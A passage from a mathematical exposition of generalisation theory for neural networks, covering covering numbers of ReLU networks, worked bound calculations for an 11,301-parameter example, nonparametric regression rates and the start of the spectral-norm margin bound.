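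Some networks are this sensitive. Suppose a network has layers of sizes 10→100→100→1, and every weight, bias and input equals 1. Each unit has the value 11 in the first hidden layer and 1,101 in the second, and the output is 110,101. Lowering every parameter by a tiny η lowers the output by about 330,201η. The formula with L = 3 and W = 100 gives a bound of 3,090,903η, about nine times as much, mainly because it counts 100 inputs instead of 10. If every parameter is 0.1 instead of 1, the output changes by only about 3,300η. But a cover has to work for the most sensitive networks in the class, however rare they are. *Approximation speed of quantized vs. unquantized ReLU neural networks and beyond* (2022) gives lower and upper bounds on the worst-case sensitivity in terms of depth, width and weight size.

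### Rounding the weights to a grid

Now round every weight towards zero to a multiple of 2^(−b). This changes each weight by less than 2^(−b) and keeps it between −B and B. Choose b as the smallest whole number for which

L (W+1)^L B^(L−1) 2^(−b) ≤ ε.

Every network in the class then lies within ε, in the sup norm over the cube, of a network with weights on the grid. The rounded networks therefore form an ε-net. The grid has at most 2^(b+1)B + 1 points, so for a fixed architecture with D parameters the net has at most

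N = (2^(b+1)B + 1)^D

members. Describing one of them takes about 1 + log₂ L + L log₂((W+1)B) + log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. Halving ε costs one more bit per weight. An extra layer costs about log₂((W+1)B) more bits for every weight in the network, on top of the weights that it adds.

*Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026) considers the inverse question of how small an error m bits can guarantee. For a single number between 0 and M, this error lies between M/2^(m+1) and M/2^m, so one parameter with an enormous range can take more bits to describe than many parameters with small ranges. The appendix on metric entropy in *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, for networks too, the parameter count bounds the number of bits only if the ranges are bounded, the precision is finite or the functions depend regularly on the parameters.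 As an extreme example, it cites Maiorov and Pinkus, who constructed a smooth increasing activation with which networks of two hidden layers and fixed width can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region.

Ou and Bölcskei's theorem covers all architectures with at most L layers and width at most W at once. For ε below 1/2 it gives

log₂ N ≤ 30 W²L log₂( (W+1)^L B^L / ε ).

The factor W²L is a proxy for the number of parameters, and the constant 30 accounts for the smaller architectures and some rounding up in the algebra. Ou and Bölcskei say that this half of their theorem is not conceptually new. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) has a bound of the same form for general Lipschitz activations.

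### A matching lower bound

The new half of the theorem is a lower bound. If W and L are both at least 60, then

log₂ N ≥ c W²L log₂( (W+1)^L B^L / ε ),  with c = 1/92,160,000.

A set of functions that are pairwise more than 2ε apart gives a lower bound on the covering number. No member of an ε-net can be within ε of two of them, so the net must have at least as many members as the set.

Ou and Bölcskei use zigzag functions of a single input, with K equally spaced breakpoints and a freely chosen height between −E and E at each. Counting only heights far enough apart to be distinguished at accuracy ε gives roughly K log₂(E/(8εK)) bits. The first half of the layers can produce every such zigzag with K of order W²L, but only at tiny heights, which the second half amplifies. Each amplifying layer adds up copies of its input, which multiplies the heights by a factor of order WB. The final heights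 therefore grow exponentially with L, and log₂ E is of order L log₂(WB). Multiplying this by K gives the same order as the upper bound.

The proof measures distance by the average absolute difference over the interval, which is never larger than the sup-norm distance. The count therefore has the same order whether the error is averaged over inputs or taken at its worst case.

However, the two constants differ by a factor of 2.8 billion. For W = L = 60, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the theorem places the metric entropy between 0.85 bits and 2.3 billion bits. An earlier inequality in the proof raises the lower bound to about 800 bits, which is still very little for a class with more than 200,000 parameters. Ou and Bölcskei chose the constants to simplify the exposition and note that they could be improved. The theorem establishes how the entropy grows with W, L, B and ε, but gives little information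 about its value for a particular network.

The lower bound also depends on huge outputs. Even in this smallest case, the zigzags reach heights above 10²⁹. Clipping the outputs to [0, 1] to keep the loss bounded removes most of the differences that the proof counts.

### What tightness rules out

For this class in the sup norm, a better cover can improve only the constant. Getting a bound that grows more slowly requires restricting the class further, measuring distance only on the sample, or avoiding a cover of the whole class.

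The lower bound also limits how far networks can be compressed after training. Suppose that every function in a class G lies within ε of some function in a class F. An ε-net of F then yields a 4ε-net of G with no more members, so F cannot be much simpler than G. Ou and Bölcskei use this to show that a smaller architecture can reproduce every network of width W and depth L exactly only if its own width squared times its depth is at least a constant times W²L. If a small error is acceptable, the number of weights can be of lower order than W²L only if their magnitudes are allowed to be exponentially larger.

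The covering-number bounds also apply to quantisation, the replacement of real-valued weights by values from a finite set. The number of bits per weight needed to guarantee an error of at most ε for every network in the class is proportional to log₂((W+1)^L B^L/ε). Rounding to an evenly spaced grid already needs only this many bits, up to a constant factor, so an algorithm that searches for all the quantised weights jointly can reduce the number of bits needed for the guarantee by at most a constant factor.

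All these limits concern the worst network in the class, so a particular trained network may still compress very well. Because the constants are so far apart, the compression result does not rule out a thousandfold reduction even for the whole class.

### The one-scale bound

To get from the cover to a generalisation bound, suppose that the loss has absolute value at most M and is κ-Lipschitz in the prediction. Let N be the size of an ε-net over the sample, or the largest such size if it varies from sample to sample. Jiao and colleagues then bound the expected two-sided uniform deviation by

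2M √( 2 ln(2N) / n ) + 2κε.

Symmetrisation reduces the problem to bounding twice the largest correlation of the losses with random signs. On the sample, each function lies within ε of a member of the net, so replacing it with that member changes the correlation by at most κε. The net may depend on the data but not on the signs, so Massart's lemma, the finite maximum inequality for random signs, applies to the N vectors of losses and their negatives, each of length at most M√n. Doubling the sum of these two bounds gives the formula. A guarantee that holds for a single sample with probability at least 1 − δ adds a term M√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

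The first term measures random fluctuation at the members of the net, and the second measures the error from rounding each function to a nearby member. The method is called "one-scale" because it uses a single ε.

Our grid of rounded weights is a net over the whole domain, so it works for every sample. Since we can fix it before seeing the data, we can skip the random signs and apply the finite maximum inequality directly. For losses between 0 and 1, this gives a fluctuation term of √(ln(2N)/(2n)), a quarter of the general term with M = 1. Petersen and Zech similarly use a union bound over a net with ε = 1/√n. Their sensitivity estimate allows any activation with a bounded slope, but it is looser. For the 10→100→100→1 network, their estimate is about 450 million instead of 3.1 million, which requires seven more bits per weight.

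### An example with 11,301 parameters

This network has 1,100 parameters in its first layer, 10,100 in its second and 101 in its third, so D = 11,301. We set B = 1, ε = 0.01 and n = 60,000. We clip the outputs to the interval from 0 to 1, which never increases the distance between two functions, and use the absolute error as the loss, with labels in the same interval. Then M = κ = 1.

The sensitivity is 3 × 101³ = 3,090,903. Keeping the rounding error below 0.01 requires b = 29, and the grid from −1 to 1 then has just over 2³⁰ points. Each weight takes about 30 bits, so

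ln N ≈ 11,301 × 30 × 0.693 ≈ 235,000.

The fluctuation term is 2√(2 × 235,000 / 60,000) ≈ 5.6 and the rounding term is 0.02. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing the fluctuation term to 0.1 would take about 190 million examples, or more than 16,000 per parameter. The direct version gives a fluctuation term of 1.4 and needs about 12 million examples to reach 0.1. By contrast, every network in Petersen and Zech's comparison of well-known image classifiers had more parameters than its 1.2 million training images, and the largest had about a thousand parameters per image.

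The class of all functions from the 60,000 sample points to values between 0 and 1 has a net with ε = 0.01 that uses fifty values per point. The logarithm of this net's size is 60,000 × ln 50, or about 234,700, which is slightly less than our figure for the network. With this many examples, then, our count does not distinguish the network from a class that can memorise anything.

Changing ε has little effect. Halving it raises the fluctuation term only from 5.60 to 5.69, and a coarser net lowers the term by a similarly small amount. A better estimate of the sensitivity Λ would help more, but not enough. Even if Λ were 1, each weight would need about eight bits and the fluctuation term would be 2.9.

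### Counting patterns instead of weights

The cover above requires bounded weights. Without a bound, a ReLU network can produce arbitrarily steep ramps. Like the step functions from the first section, these ramps have no finite net over the domain in the sup norm for small ε, even after clipping. On a finite sample, though, they produce only a limited number of patterns, and the VC dimension controls how many.

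The VC dimension k, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way, is 2 for the indicator functions of intervals on a line. They can label two points in all four ways, but with three points they cannot pick out the outer two without the middle one. Half-spaces in d dimensions have k = d + 1. On n ≥ k points, a class with VC dimension k produces at most (en/k)^k labellings, where e ≈ 2.718. Massart's lemma then leads to the bound that Petersen and Zech give for the error rate of a classifier: with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

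√( 2k ln(en/k) / n ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The first term is 1.41 when n = k and falls to 0.1 at about 1,700 examples per unit of VC dimension.

For real-valued outputs, the pseudo-dimension v plays the same role. It is the largest number of points for which we can choose thresholds, one per point, so that the class realises every pattern of outputs above and below them. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and n ≥ v, a net over the sample needs at most (4en/(εv))^v functions. For ReLU networks, Jiao and colleagues quote a bound of the form

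v ≤ C D L ln(eD),

with an unspecified constant C and no condition on the size of the weights. The proof fixes the sample and divides the space of all weights into regions, according to which units are active on which examples. Within a region, the output at each sample point is a polynomial in the weights, and polynomials of limited degree in D variables can produce only so many patterns of signs. Ou and Bölcskei describe the known bounds on the VC dimension of ReLU networks as nearly tight.

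The two routes give counts of similar order. Rounding the weights gives an ln N of about D L ln((W+1)B) when depth dominates, whereas the pseudo-dimension route gives about D L ln D times a further logarithm, ln(4en/(εv)). The extra factor appears because the pseudo-dimension route allows weights of any size. For the example, setting C = 1 gives v ≈ 350,000, which is more than the number of examples, so the covering bound does not apply. Reducing the one-scale fluctuation term to 0.1 would take about 4.6 billion examples by the pseudo-dimension route, compared with 190 million by rounding the weights.

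ln N grows slowly with the weight limit B. Raising B from 1 to a million takes the example from 30 to about 90 bits per weight, which only triples ln N. The user has to choose B before seeing the data, or spread the failure probability over B = 1, 2, 4 and so on.

The better route also depends on the activation. Petersen and Zech give the example of classifiers with a single parameter w that return 1 when sin(wx) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Their VC dimension is infinite because, with no limit on w, some value of w produces any given labelling of suitably chosen points. If |w| ≤ 1,000 and x lies between 0 and 1, however, 100,000 functions form a net with ε = 0.01 for the scores sin(wx), so ln N is only 11.5. Jiao and colleagues also prefer to cover the parameters for networks with the smooth activation tanh, although finite bounds on the pseudo-dimension exist.

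Unlike a cover of the weights, the VC dimension k also gives a lower bound on the error that any learning algorithm can achieve. For every algorithm and every sample size n, there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, the error rate of the chosen classifier exceeds the best in the class by more than √(k/(320n)). A guarantee of small excess error for all distributions therefore requires n to be large compared with k. But the distribution in the theorem is chosen to be hard for the algorithm, and real data need not resemble it. The constants are also small, so at n = k the lower bound on the excess error is only 0.056.

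### Networks that compute the same function

The size of the rounded cover is a count of weight settings, and many settings define the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023) therefore keeps only one setting from each family of equivalent ones, for instance the one with the biases of each hidden layer in descending order. This divides the bound on the covering number by d₁!·d₂!⋯, where dᵢ is the width of the i-th hidden layer.

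For a single hidden layer of 128 units, the factor is about 10²¹⁵, which Shen compares with the number of atoms in the known universe, at most about 10⁸². Generalisation bounds depend on the logarithm of the covering number, so they improve far less. In our example, the two hidden layers of 100 units give a factor of (100!)², whose logarithm is 727. Subtracting this from 235,000 reduces it by 0.3% and lowers the fluctuation term from 5.60 to 5.59. Shen's full formula gives a somewhat larger figure, around 250,000, because its other constants are looser. He acknowledges that his bounds still scale with the number of parameters and can be vacuous for heavily over-parameterised networks.

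Other symmetries depend on the activation. With ReLU, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the function. This makes at most one parameter per hidden unit redundant, or 200 of the 11,301 here. With tanh, we can flip the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights, which saves a factor of 2 per unit. None of these symmetries can change the order of the metric entropy for large W and L, because Ou and Bölcskei's lower bound already counts distinct functions.

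### Sparse and quantised networks

Allowing at most s nonzero weights, in positions that training may choose, reduces ln N much more. Ou and Bölcskei show that the factor W²L in the upper bound then becomes the smaller of s and W²L, up to a constant. Their lower bound matches this except for a smaller width inside the logarithm. For s = 1,000 in our example, recording the positions takes about 4,900 bits and the values 30,000, so ln N falls to about 24,200.

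Quantised weights form a finite set from the start. If each weight has a bits before the binary point and b after it, the metric entropy is of order

W²L · min{ a + b, log₂( (W+1)^L 2^(aL) / ε ) }.

For large ε the second term is smaller, and the class behaves like one with real-valued weights. Below a certain ε, the entropy stops growing because an ε-net can contain every network in the class. For the 8-bit weights in the example, every useful ε is below this threshold, so we need neither the sensitivity nor a rounding term.

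The table gives the results for n = 60,000. The first two rows need a further 0.02 for rounding.

| Weights allowed | ln N | General fluctuation term | Direct fluctuation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any between −1 and 1 | 235,000 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Same, at most 1,000 nonzero | 24,200 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| 8 bits each | 62,700 | 2.9 | 0.72 |
| 1 bit each | 7,800 | 1.02 | 0.26 |

With the direct inequality, the restricted classes give gaps below 1. The bounds apply to the sparse or quantised network itself, however it was obtained. A user can therefore train at full precision, round every weight to 8 bits, measure the training error of the rounded network, and add 0.72 to get the bound. The sensitivity formula allows this rounding to change the unclipped output by as much as 24,000, but the measured training error already includes any damage from the rounding.

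## Estimating a smooth function: a case where covering bounds give near-optimal rates

The covering bound was vacuous for a network with 11,301 parameters and 60,000 examples. Statisticians often ask instead how fast the error falls as the number of examples n grows, if the network may grow too. Constant factors do not affect this rate. If the unknown function has d inputs and smoothness β, covering bounds show that a network of the right size, fitted by least squares, has a squared error of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)) up to logarithmic factors. No method has a better exponent uniformly over all such functions.

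The task, called nonparametric regression, is to estimate a function from noisy values without assuming a formula for it. The labels are y = f₀(x) + noise, where f₀ is the unknown function, x lies in the cube [0,1]^d, and the noise averages zero at every x. Smoothness β = 1 means f₀ changes between any two inputs by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. For β = 2 the same holds for its first derivatives, and so on. To keep the constants simple, we assume f₀ and the labels lie between 0 and 1, and we clip the network's outputs to that interval.

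With the squared loss, the excess risk of a predictor f is exactly its average squared distance from the truth:

R(f) − R(f₀) = E (f(x) − f₀(x))².

### Three sources of error

Let f̂ be the trained network and f̄ any member of the class that does not depend on the data. Then

R(f̂) − R(f₀) = [R(f̄) − R(f₀)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(f̄)] + [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̄) − R(f̄)].

When f̄ is the best function in the class, R(f̄) − R(f₀) is the approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data. The optimisation error is the amount by which R̂(f̂) exceeds the lowest empirical risk in the class, and it is an upper bound on R̂(f̂) − R̂(f̄). The statistical error R(f̂) − R̂(f̂) is the generalisation gap. The remaining term, R̂(f̄) − R(f̄), has mean zero because f̄ is fixed.

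A larger network reduces the approximation error. If we divide the cube into cells of side h, a polynomial in each cell can match f₀ to within about h^β. A network can combine these polynomials using a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of cells, h^(−d). With D parameters, the squared error is therefore about D^(−2β/d).

The statistical error grows with D because, at fixed depth, the metric entropy is proportional to D up to logarithmic factors, which makes the uniform deviation of order √(D/n). Balancing this against the approximation error D^(−2β/d) gives a total error of order n^(−2β/(4β+d)), which Jiao and colleagues call the slow rate. This is slower than the optimal rate because the uniform deviation applies the same bound to predictors close to f₀ as to those far from it.

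### Small errors fluctuate less

Compare the losses of f and f₀ on the same example. Their difference, the excess loss, is

g(z) = (y − f(x))² − (y − f₀(x))² = (f₀(x) − f(x)) (2y − f(x) − f₀(x)).

The last factor lies between −2 and 2, so g² is at most 4(f(x) − f₀(x))², and taking expectations gives

E g² ≤ 4 E g.

This is an instance of the variance condition, E g² ≤ α E g for some constant α. Subtracting the loss of f₀ matters because even that loss, which equals the squared noise, varies from example to example. The same noise enters both predictors' losses, so most of it cancels when the predictors are close.

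For a predictor with excess risk 0.01, the condition limits the standard deviation of the average excess loss over 10,000 examples to 0.002. Such a predictor will rarely have a lower average loss than f₀ on the sample. For an excess risk of 0.0001, the limit is 0.0002, twice the excess risk, so the sample cannot reliably distinguish the predictor from f₀.

For a finite class of N predictors, Bernstein's inequality turns this into a bound. It resembles Hoeffding's inequality but uses the variance. Write r for the excess risk of f, r̂ for its average excess loss on the sample, and H for ln N + ln(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

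r ≤ r̂ + √(8rH/n) + 4H/(3n).

The square root is at most r/2 + 4H/n, since a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. Moving r/2 to the left and doubling gives

r ≤ 2r̂ + 11H/n.

The statistical term is now of order ln N/n instead of √(ln N/n). For an infinite class with an ε-net over the domain, replacing each function by its nearest net member adds at most 6ε. The smaller statistical term comes with a factor of 2 on the empirical term, and hence on the approximation error, but this does not affect the rate.

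Because of the constants, the benefit appears only when n is large. Ignoring rounding, the term 11 ln N/n is smaller than the earlier √(ln N/(2n)) only when n exceeds 242 ln N. For the network with 11,301 parameters, this threshold is about 57 million examples, where both terms are about 0.045.

### Localisation

The short proof above requires a net that does not depend on the data. With a net over the sample, such as the one from the pseudo-dimension, the proof needs localisation, which treats predictors with small excess risk separately from the rest. Jiao and colleagues start with the predictors whose excess risk is at most r. Their excess losses have a second moment of at most αr, so the vectors in Massart's lemma are short, and the expected value of the largest deviation among these predictors is of order √(αr ln N/n) plus smaller terms. Once r is a large enough multiple of ln N/n, this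 expected value is a small fraction of r.

Bousquet's inequality, a relative of McDiarmid's that accounts for the variance, extends the bound from the average to a single sample. Repeating the argument for 2r, 4r, 8r and so on covers the whole class, and the failure probabilities shrink fast enough to sum to at most δ. The result has the same form as the finite bound, but with unspecified constants. Using Bousquet's inequality instead of McDiarmid's without localising would not improve the rate.

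Fast rates are not available for every problem. The lower bound √(k/(320n)) for a class of VC dimension k rules them out in binary classification without restrictions on the distribution.

### Choosing the size of the network

With the faster statistical term, the best D solves D^(−2β/d) = D/n. This gives D = n^(d/(2β+d)) parameters and a squared error of order

n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

Jiao and colleagues prove this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth with clipped outputs and no limit on the weights.

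For β = 1 and d = 10, the squared error falls like n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times the data, compared with 128 times at the slow rate. If all constants and logarithms were 1, a network trained on a million examples would need 100,000 parameters and have a squared error of 0.1, compared with the 0.25 guaranteed by always predicting 1/2. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 64 million examples and 3.2 million parameters.

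This is the curse of dimensionality, and no estimator can avoid it on the full class of smooth functions. Suppose the cube is divided into m^d cells, each of which may or may not contain a bump of height m^(−β). Every pattern of bumps defines a function of smoothness β. Each cell contains about n/m^d examples, so averaging reduces the variance of the noise there to about m^d/n. When this variance exceeds m^(−2β), the squared height of a bump, the data are not enough to tell which bumps are present. The two are equal at m = n^(1/(2β+d)), and the squared error from wrong guesses is then of order m^(−2β) = n^(−2β/(2β+d)). Fano's inequality, which bounds the chance of identifying one of many candidates from limited information, makes the argument rigorous. In the example with a million points in ten dimensions, m is only about three.

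A lower bound on the worst-case error of the best possible method is called a minimax lower bound. Charles Stone obtained the rate in 1982, and *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) lists several later papers that attain it with networks. In Jiao and colleagues' review, the upper and lower bounds match only in their exponents, because the lower bound assumes Gaussian noise and the upper bound assumes bounded noise.

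If the inputs lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension d′ within the cube, d′ replaces d in the rate and the exponent improves. With β = 1 and a two-dimensional surface, halving the error takes four times the data, although the constant may still depend on d. If the inputs only lie near the surface, the exponent in current bounds still depends somewhat on d.

### Functions built from simpler functions

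Stone's rate applies equally to older methods such as splines, so it gives no reason to prefer networks. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, gave one by assuming that f₀ is a composition of simpler functions. At stage i of the composition, each component depends on at most tᵢ variables and has smoothness βᵢ. The rate is then, up to logarithms, the slowest among the stages:

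φₙ = maxᵢ n^(−2βᵢ*/(2βᵢ* + tᵢ)),

where βᵢ* is βᵢ multiplied by the smoothness of every later stage that is rougher than β = 1. The correction is necessary because a rough outer function, such as a square root, spoils the smoothness of whatever goes into it.

In an additive function f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), for example, the first stage uses one variable at a time, and the sum that follows is infinitely smooth. For β = 1 the rate is therefore n^(−2/3) in any dimension, so halving the error takes 2.8 times the data instead of 64 times. Schmidt-Hieber also proves that φₙ is a minimax lower bound when no later stage has components with more variables than the stages before it. Estimators based on wavelets, a classical family of localised basis functions, cannot exploit the structure, and for functions of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d) with h of smoothness 1, they do no better than n^(−2/(2+d)).

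The advantage may appear only at large sample sizes. Schmidt-Hieber's bound contains an extra factor of log³ n, which he considers a likely artefact of the proof. With a million examples, φₙ is 0.0001 for the additive function, but log³ n is about 2,600, so the bound is about 0.26 even if its constant is 1.

Schmidt-Hieber's networks have a depth of order log n, weights between −1 and 1, and about nφₙ log n nonzero weights. In the additive example, that is about 1,400 for a million examples if the constant is 1. The nonzero weights can be anywhere in a much larger network, even one with more parameters than examples. The statistical term is the metric entropy of these sparse networks divided by n, so it depends mainly on the number of nonzero weights and hardly on the network's total size. But the right number of nonzero weights depends on the function's smoothness, which is unknown, and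 Schmidt-Hieber leaves open whether it could be chosen automatically by penalising nonzero weights.

### Removing the logarithms

For functions of one variable with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1, Ou and Bölcskei prove a bound with no logarithmic factor. It is a constant times n^(−2/3), where the constant depends only on the noise level, but they do not state its value. The previous best bound for deep, fully connected networks was of order (log n)⁶ n^(−2/3). With a constant of 1, that earlier bound falls below 1 only at about 25 trillion examples.

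They use networks of fixed width whose depth L grows with n. Such a network approximates any of these functions to within a multiple of 1/L², so the squared approximation error is of order 1/L⁴. The metric entropy is of order L(L + log(1/ε)), because there are about L weights and each needs about L + log(1/ε) bits. Since log(1/ε) is of order log n, which is smaller than L for large n, the entropy is of order L². Balancing 1/L⁴ against the entropy divided by n, L²/n, gives L of order n^(1/6) and an error of order n^(−2/3). Earlier proofs allowed weights of any size and had to use the VC dimension, which introduced the extra logarithms. Ou and Bölcskei state that the improvement extends to several variables but omit the details.

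Their paper also explains why covering numbers work so well here. By a theorem of Yang and Barron, the optimal squared error κ² for a bounded class of target functions solves, under a mild condition,

κ² = (metric entropy of the targets at scale κ) / n.

For functions of smoothness β in d dimensions, the entropy is of order κ^(−d/β), which again gives Stone's rate. A network class therefore attains this rate if it approximates every target to within about κ and its entropy is of the same order as that of the targets. Choosing D as a function of n meets this condition up to logarithmic factors. A network with far more freely adjustable weights than examples does not meet it.

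One way to allow such networks is to limit the size of the weights instead of their number. Jiao and colleagues derive a rate of n^(−β/(d+1+2β)) for arbitrarily wide networks under a norm limit. With β = 1 and d = 10, halving the error takes about 8,000 times the data. They also cite Yang and Zhou, who recover the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, for shallow ReLU networks when β is below (d+3)/2.

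### Including the training algorithm

All the rates so far require training to reach, or nearly reach, the lowest empirical risk in the class. Schmidt-Hieber shows that this requirement is necessary for his sparse networks, because if the expected optimisation error is larger than φₙ L log² n, the squared error is of the same order as that error. He does not prove that gradient descent makes the optimisation error small.

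Low empirical risk does not ensure good generalisation without a limit on the function class. As *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) recounts, several groups proved that gradient descent finds a global minimum for over-parameterised networks, but Kohler and Krzyżak showed in 2021 that the resulting estimates do not generalise well.

Michael Kohler and co-authors therefore analyse a special architecture, which *Statistically guided deep learning* (2025) describes as a huge linear combination of many small networks. In one of these results, which Jiao and colleagues present in detail, the output is Σ cₖφₖ(x), where each φₖ is a separate ReLU sub-network. The sub-networks start with random weights, and every coefficient cₖ starts at zero. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves the inner weights back to within distance 1 of their starting point if necessary,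 and keeps the sum of the |cₖ| below a limit.

That limit controls generalisation because the Rademacher complexity of the combination is at most the limit times the complexity of a single sub-network, however many sub-networks are combined. Optimisation is tractable because the squared loss is convex in the coefficients when the inner weights are fixed. With enough random sub-networks, some start close to the ones that a good approximation of f₀ requires. Gradient descent on the coefficients then does at least as well as a combination of those, up to a small error. The proof treats movement of the inner weights as a source of error to keep small. Like Jentzen and Welti's analysis of random starting points, it relies on random initialisation to provide good inner weights.

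The resulting squared error is of order (log n)⁵ n^(−β/(2β+d)). The exponent is half the minimax exponent because the proof uses the slower statistical term. For β = 1 and d = 10, halving the error takes about 4,000 times the data. The theorem also sets the width of each sub-network at 18 × 10¹¹ in this case. The number of sub-networks must grow faster than n^(c(log n + 1)) for some constant c. For c = 1 and a thousand examples, this expression is more than 10²³.

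*On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (Kohler, 2025) comes much closer to the optimal rate for networks with the smooth logistic activation, with all the weights trained by gradient descent. For logistic parallel networks and β of at least 1/2, Jiao and colleagues quote an exponent arbitrarily close to the minimax one, without the projection step. The guarantee still requires a prescribed initialisation and full-sample gradients, and it does not extend to stochastic gradient descent without projection. None of these proofs for parallel networks covers ordinary dense or convolutional networks trained in the usual way.

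Another line of work uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes networks so wide that their weights barely move during training, so they behave much like linear models with fixed features. Here, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves minimax-optimal rates for deep networks under both full and stochastic gradient descent, with only mild over-parameterisation. The rates match those of the corresponding kernel methods, so they do not explain any advantage networks gain by learning new features. *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (2026) obtains a nearly minimax rate for a much narrower class of target functions.

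## The spectral-norm margin bound: covering a network layer by layer

Rounding the weights of the network with 11,301 parameters took about 30 bits per parameter, regardless of their trained values. Norm-based bounds depend instead on the size of the trained weight matrices. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) proved one that does not depend directly on the number of parameters and depends on the width only through a logarithm. They rejected counting labellings, as the VC dimension does, because standard networks can fit any labels on their training set. Their bound is still far from usable. For a small example network it is about 1,300, and a bound of 1 is already vacuous.

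### The theorem

The network has L layers, no biases and one output per class. Its activations are ReLUs, or any other functions that leave zero at zero and never increase distances. Row j of the matrix Aᵢ holds the weights into unit j of layer i. Before seeing the data, the user fixes reference matrices M₁, …, M_L, which may be zero or the initial weights. Two norms describe each layer:

- sᵢ is the spectral norm of Aᵢ, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.
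- bᵢ is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of Aᵢ − Mᵢ, known as the (2,1) norm of the transposed matrix.

Together they give the spectral complexity

R_A = s₁s₂⋯s_L · ( Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

Let B be the root-mean-square length of the training inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

P(wrong class) ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( B R_A ln W / (γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

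where Õ hides constants and further logarithms.

For a single layer with one output and M₁ = 0, R_A is the length of the weight vector, and the main term matches the BM/(γ√n) of linear predictors. In deeper networks, the bound can still depend on width through the norms. If the reference matrices are zero, the ratio bᵢ/sᵢ lies between 1 and W. For example, a 100 × 100 identity matrix has s = 1 and b = 100. For residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest using the identity as the reference, so that bᵢ measures only the correction.

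Our example is a 10→100→100→2 network whose matrices all have spectral norm 1. To make the norms easy to compute, we assume that each matrix has equal nonzero singular values and rows of equal length. Then b₁ = 31.6, b₂ = 100 and b₃ = 2, which gives R_A ≈ 191.

### Covering one layer by random sampling

Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the inputs to one layer, and let ‖X‖ be its Frobenius norm. The layer has m units and computes XA, where column j of A holds the weights into unit j. Suppose the lengths of these columns add up to at most b. We want a net for all such products XA in the Frobenius norm.

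Maurey's sparsification lemma treats XA as a weighted average of simple blocks and approximates it by averaging a small random sample of them. Each block takes one column of X, rescales it to length 1, gives it a plus or minus sign, and places it in one of the m output columns, with zeros everywhere else. There are 2dm such blocks. In the expansion of XA, the block for input i and unit j has a coefficient of size |Aᵢⱼ| times the length of the i-th column of X. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sizes of all the coefficients add up to at most b‖X‖. Hence XA is b‖X‖ times a weighted average of blocks. (If the coefficients add up to less, a block and its negative can share the remaining weight and cancel.)

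Now draw k blocks independently, with probabilities equal to their weights, and multiply their average by b‖X‖. The expected result is XA. Since the errors of the k draws are independent and have mean zero, their cross terms vanish, and the expected squared distance from XA is at most b²‖X‖²/k. At least one selection of k blocks must do as well as the average. Taking k = b²‖X‖²/ε², rounded up, guarantees a selection within ε of XA. There are at most (2dm)^k selections, so

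ln N ≤ ⌈b²‖X‖²/ε²⌉ ln(2dm).

The accuracy depends on the number of draws, not the number of blocks, just as an opinion poll's accuracy depends on its sample size and hardly on the country's population. Nobody has to carry out the draws, because the proof uses randomness only to show that a good selection exists.

The metric entropy of the rounded weights was proportional to the number of weights but grew only like ln(1/ε). Here the entropy grows logarithmically with the number of weights but like 1/ε² as ε shrinks, so rounding gives the smaller count once ε is small enough. If the lemma limits the Frobenius norm of A instead of the summed column lengths, its bound has an extra factor of m.

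### Passing the error through later layers

We build the net for the whole network from the first layer upwards. For each member of the net for layer i − 1, we cover everything that layer i could compute from that member's values, with an error of at most εᵢ. If eᵢ is the total error after layer i, then

eᵢ ≤ sᵢeᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ,

because Aᵢ stretches the earlier error by at most sᵢ and the activation does not increase it. The cover in the sup norm had the factor WB in this place, with B the limit on individual weights. For a 100 × 100 matrix of ones, both factors are 100. For an orthogonal matrix of the same size, the spectral norm is 1.

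The next step requires the centres of each net to obey the norm limits. Moving each centre to a nearby member of the class ensures this and at most doubles the distances. The constants below omit this factor of two.

Unrolling the recursion gives a final error of at most Σᵢ εᵢ sᵢ₊₁⋯s_L. The values entering layer i have Frobenius norm at most ‖X‖s₁⋯sᵢ₋₁. Since the numbers of choices at successive layers multiply, their logarithms add:

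ln N ≤ ln(2W²) Σᵢ bᵢ²‖X‖²(s₁⋯sᵢ₋₁)² / εᵢ².

### Dividing the error among the layers

It remains to choose the εᵢ. Let ηᵢ = εᵢ sᵢ₊₁⋯s_L be the part of the final error that comes from layer i, and let tᵢ = bᵢ/sᵢ. The sum then becomes

‖X‖²(s₁⋯s_L)² Σᵢ tᵢ²/ηᵢ²,  where Σᵢ ηᵢ = ε.

At the best allocation, shifting a little error from one layer to another brings no gain. The derivative of tᵢ²/ηᵢ² must therefore be the same for every layer, so tᵢ²/ηᵢ³ is constant and ηᵢ is proportional to tᵢ^(2/3). Inserting this allocation gives

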